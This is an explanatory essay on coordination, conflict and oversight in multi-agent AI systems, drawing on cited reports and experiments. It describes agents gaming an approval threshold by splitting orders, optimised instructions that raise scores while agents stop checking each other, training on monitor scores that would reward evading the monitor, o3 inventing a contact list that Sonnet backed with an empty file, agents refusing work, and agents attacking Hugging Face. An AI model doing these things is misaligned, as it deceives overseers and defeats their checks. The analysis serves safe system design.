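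| Training | Work under contracts that reward results | Have their dispositions shaped in advance | Depends on what the training rewards |

AI agents are not paid, so they have no wage to bargain over and no agency rent to protect. But a developer can recreate the conflict by giving agents rival targets. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine a shop in which one agent must keep products in stock and another must limit the money tied up in stock. The first orders more, and the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical, so the second requires approval for orders above $10,000. The first responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999, and the shop loses its bulk discounts. Malenfant's results make this scenario plausible for models that follow stated payoffs closely.

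The billing team had bargaining power because it could leave and the firm couldn't replace its skill. An AI agent has no such power over its principal, because a developer can pass the agent's notes and instructions to a replacement. But the principal loses a threat too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are often temporary. Both points are inferred from how agents work, not from experiments. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues' consultancy, where some agents refused to work on a proposal and the rest of the team carried on without them.

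Agents' actions are easy to record but slow for people to review. If 40 agents each take 30 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs a minute to check each action, she can check only 60 of the 1,200, or one in twenty. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers in this position may start approving everything by reflex, and suggest planting known errors to find out how many the reviewers catch. They also advise developers not to train agents on a monitor's scores, because this would reward the agents for evading the monitor.

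An agent that starts each task with an empty memory can't carry over old quarrels, but it also can't build a reputation for keeping promises. Lasting memory can preserve mistakes as well as quarrels. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. This was a shared error rather than a conflict, because the agents all wanted the same thing.

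Selection cannot favour one identical copy of an agent over another, but identical copies also share every flaw. Reid and colleagues say these shared flaws have no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. Copies stop being identical once they receive different instructions or build up different memories.

### Agents that share the same weights

Agents that run on the same model can still have conflicting goals. They share weights, and so probably general dispositions such as a tendency to agree with people, but this rules out only the conflicts that would have come from differences in training. The two agents that disagree over stock, for example, could be copies of one model, because their conflict comes entirely from their instructions.

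Shared weights have a clearer effect on checking, because reviewers with the same weights can miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, one in ten still gets through, so the second review doesn't help.

Different models make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, two random guesses would match a third of the time. Copies of one model would presumably match even more often.

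The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes shared blind spots from conformity, where agents change their answers to agree with one another. Copies of a model can share a blind spot without communicating, so the remedy is to use different models. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have voted reduces conformity, but it doesn't help if they would all have given the same wrong answer anyway. Mixing models also has limits, since the false contact list spread through a team of models from several companies, and visible differences in model family can harm cooperation.

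Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put one AI agent in charge of another that ran on the same underlying model. In the first phase, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money by giving away goods and agreeing to discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it.

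The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Cash, the manager, turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

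The generosity moved from discounts to refunds, much as the teacher's effort moved from discussion to drills. This looks like the usual result of controlling one activity and neglecting another, but a simpler explanation is that Cash was as eager to please customers as Claudius was, and so, unlike Tirole's inspector, went along without a bribe.

The two agents missed the same things. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

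Anthropic found other changes more useful. It made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led Claudius to quote higher prices and more realistic delivery times. It also added an agent called Clothius to make custom merchandise, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than the manager partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

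Anthropic also upgraded the model, added tools and rewrote the instructions, and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the profits don't measure the effect of any single change. The refunds and approvals are better evidence about Cash, the manager, because it made or allowed them.

### Training in place of a contract

An employer takes people's preferences largely as given and uses contracts to manage the resulting conflict. A developer can change an agent's dispositions before it starts work, which could in principle remove the conflict. But a developer trains on what it can measure, and the agent may learn to score well without doing the intended work.

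Malenfant found an example by using an automatic method that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score. Like training the weights, this method rewards whatever scores well. With the new instructions, teams running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 100% of games, up from 22%, but the rate at which agents checked for each other fell from 51% to 0.3%. In these games, the option that looked best was always the unsafe one, so an agent could avoid it without help. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the teams never succeeded.

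A second method uses pairs of games that look the same but have different unsafe options, and compares the results with and without a check. It credits a check only when it improves the result, similar to a difference reward. Teams running on Muse and Opus then reliably completed the whole process, even after the pattern changed. Smaller models learned to check but still had trouble using what their partners told them.

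Training can also create a disposition that suits one job and harms another. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat business decisions as a friend would. A contract that pays for profit wouldn't necessarily change that disposition. Stricter instructions eventually helped curb its discounts.

### Whether language-model teams are really organisations

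La Malfa and colleagues argue that many language-model teams lack properties that researchers on multi-agent systems have assumed since the 1980s and 1990s. An intelligent agent is usually defined as one that reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and deals socially with other agents, for example by negotiating or working out what those agents want. Language models can do the first two, but developers mostly train each model individually to answer users. Cooperation then comes from a script or from a central program that passes one model's output to the next, and some teams do little more than take a majority vote.

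They also found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting without waiting for one another, although one list of papers in the field has more than 1,400 entries. They acknowledge that many developers consider central coordination sufficient. It may be sufficient for developers who only want working software.

Theories of bargaining and rivalry have little to explain if a program determines which agent acts and what it sees. A 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, based on consultations with companies, suggests that this is true of many current products. Few of the companies deliberately connect agents from different parts of the business. Customer-service systems often have only one agent active at a time, and it receives the whole earlier conversation. Coding tools that send work to several sub-agents are an exception.

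The sceptics' argument is weaker against the theory of divided goals. The workshop that drowned out the call centre did harm without needing to negotiate or guess anyone's intentions, and an agent with a badly chosen target can do the same. The argument also dates from 2025 and relies largely on older systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recruited one another and divided up work without a central program telling them to.

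The Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, takes a more practical view in its 2025 report and its 2026 report for the Australian government. In the first, it suggests that clear roles, limited permissions and good communication may be as useful for agents as for staff. In the second, it adds separating duties, so that no single agent can both start and approve an important action. It also says that other practices fail because agents act too fast for people to step in, or because there is nobody to punish. Both reports stress that a person must remain answerable for what the agents do.

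One of their recommendations is to pass requests between agents on forms, as offices have long done. In an example from the 2026 report, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a short note that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. A form with an empty box for the airport would have prompted the booking agent to ask. This is a coordination failure, and fixing it doesn't require a theory of what agents want.

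The two reports have mostly the same authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both review other people's research and do not test whether the practices they recommend reduce failures. Project Vend's experience with procedures and separate roles fits their advice, but that evidence comes from only one shop.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose three AI agents, a planner, a coder and a tester, build the checkout page for an online shop. The planner gives the coder a list of features and the tester a list of tests. In 40 of 100 attempts, the finished page charges the wrong tax. The developer can restart the agents from the same point and change one thing at a time, which no firm can do with its staff.

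| Change | Likely cause if faults become rarer | Why the result may be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Give all three agents the full goal | The planner divided the goal badly | The full goal may also contain a fact that an agent lacked |
| Let every agent see all files and messages | An agent lacked information that another had | Agents may also behave better because others can see their work, or get lost in the extra text |
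| Score everyone on whether the page works | Separate targets pulled the agents apart | Some models ignore stated scores, so no improvement proves little |
| Let the tester block a release | Nobody knew who had the final say | Authority can override a clash of goals without removing it |
| Run the tester on a different model | The coder and tester shared a blind spot | The new model may simply be a better tester |
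| Give the whole job to a single agent | Something about the teamwork caused the faults | A single agent has the full goal, all the information and the final say at once |

A good first test is to run a single agent on the same task, with the same budget as the team so that the comparison is fair. If it makes the same mistakes as often as the team, the task or the model is probably the problem, and rearranging the team may not help.

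The developer also needs enough attempts, because the same team can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a change reduces the faults from 40 in 100 attempts to 30 in 100, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 400 attempts both before and after the change, the same rates would differ by about three standard errors. Reid and colleagues warn in a 2025 report that even small changes in wording can alter how agents behave. The developer should therefore also test new wording with the same meaning as the old, to see how much the results vary from wording alone.

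If giving everyone the full goal helps, the cause may still be unclear. The developer can then go back to the original instructions and add only the missing fact, such as that some customers pay no tax. If this helps just as much, the problem was that the tester lacked information. If it doesn't, and the tester still follows its narrow list, the more likely cause is that the goal was divided.

To test for a shared blind spot, the developer can also run all three roles on the new model. If this team fails as often as the all-old team, but a mixed team fails less often than either, the two models probably miss different faults. If the all-new team fails least often, the new model is probably just more capable.

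A developer who changes one thing at a time can miss a fault that has two causes. Suppose the tester doesn't know about the tax exemption and also has no power to block a release. Telling it about the exemption won't help on its own, because the planner can ignore its warning, and neither will giving it a veto, because it won't know which releases to block. The faults stop only when the developer makes both changes.

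The messages can reveal such cases. The developer can check whether the tester knew about the exemption, whether it warned the others, and whether anyone acted on the warning. Malenfant records each of these steps separately because the final result can mislead. The Muse teams that had almost stopped checking for each other looked perfect until the pattern changed. A developer who thinks the checkout page is fixed should therefore try it on kinds of orders the team hasn't seen.
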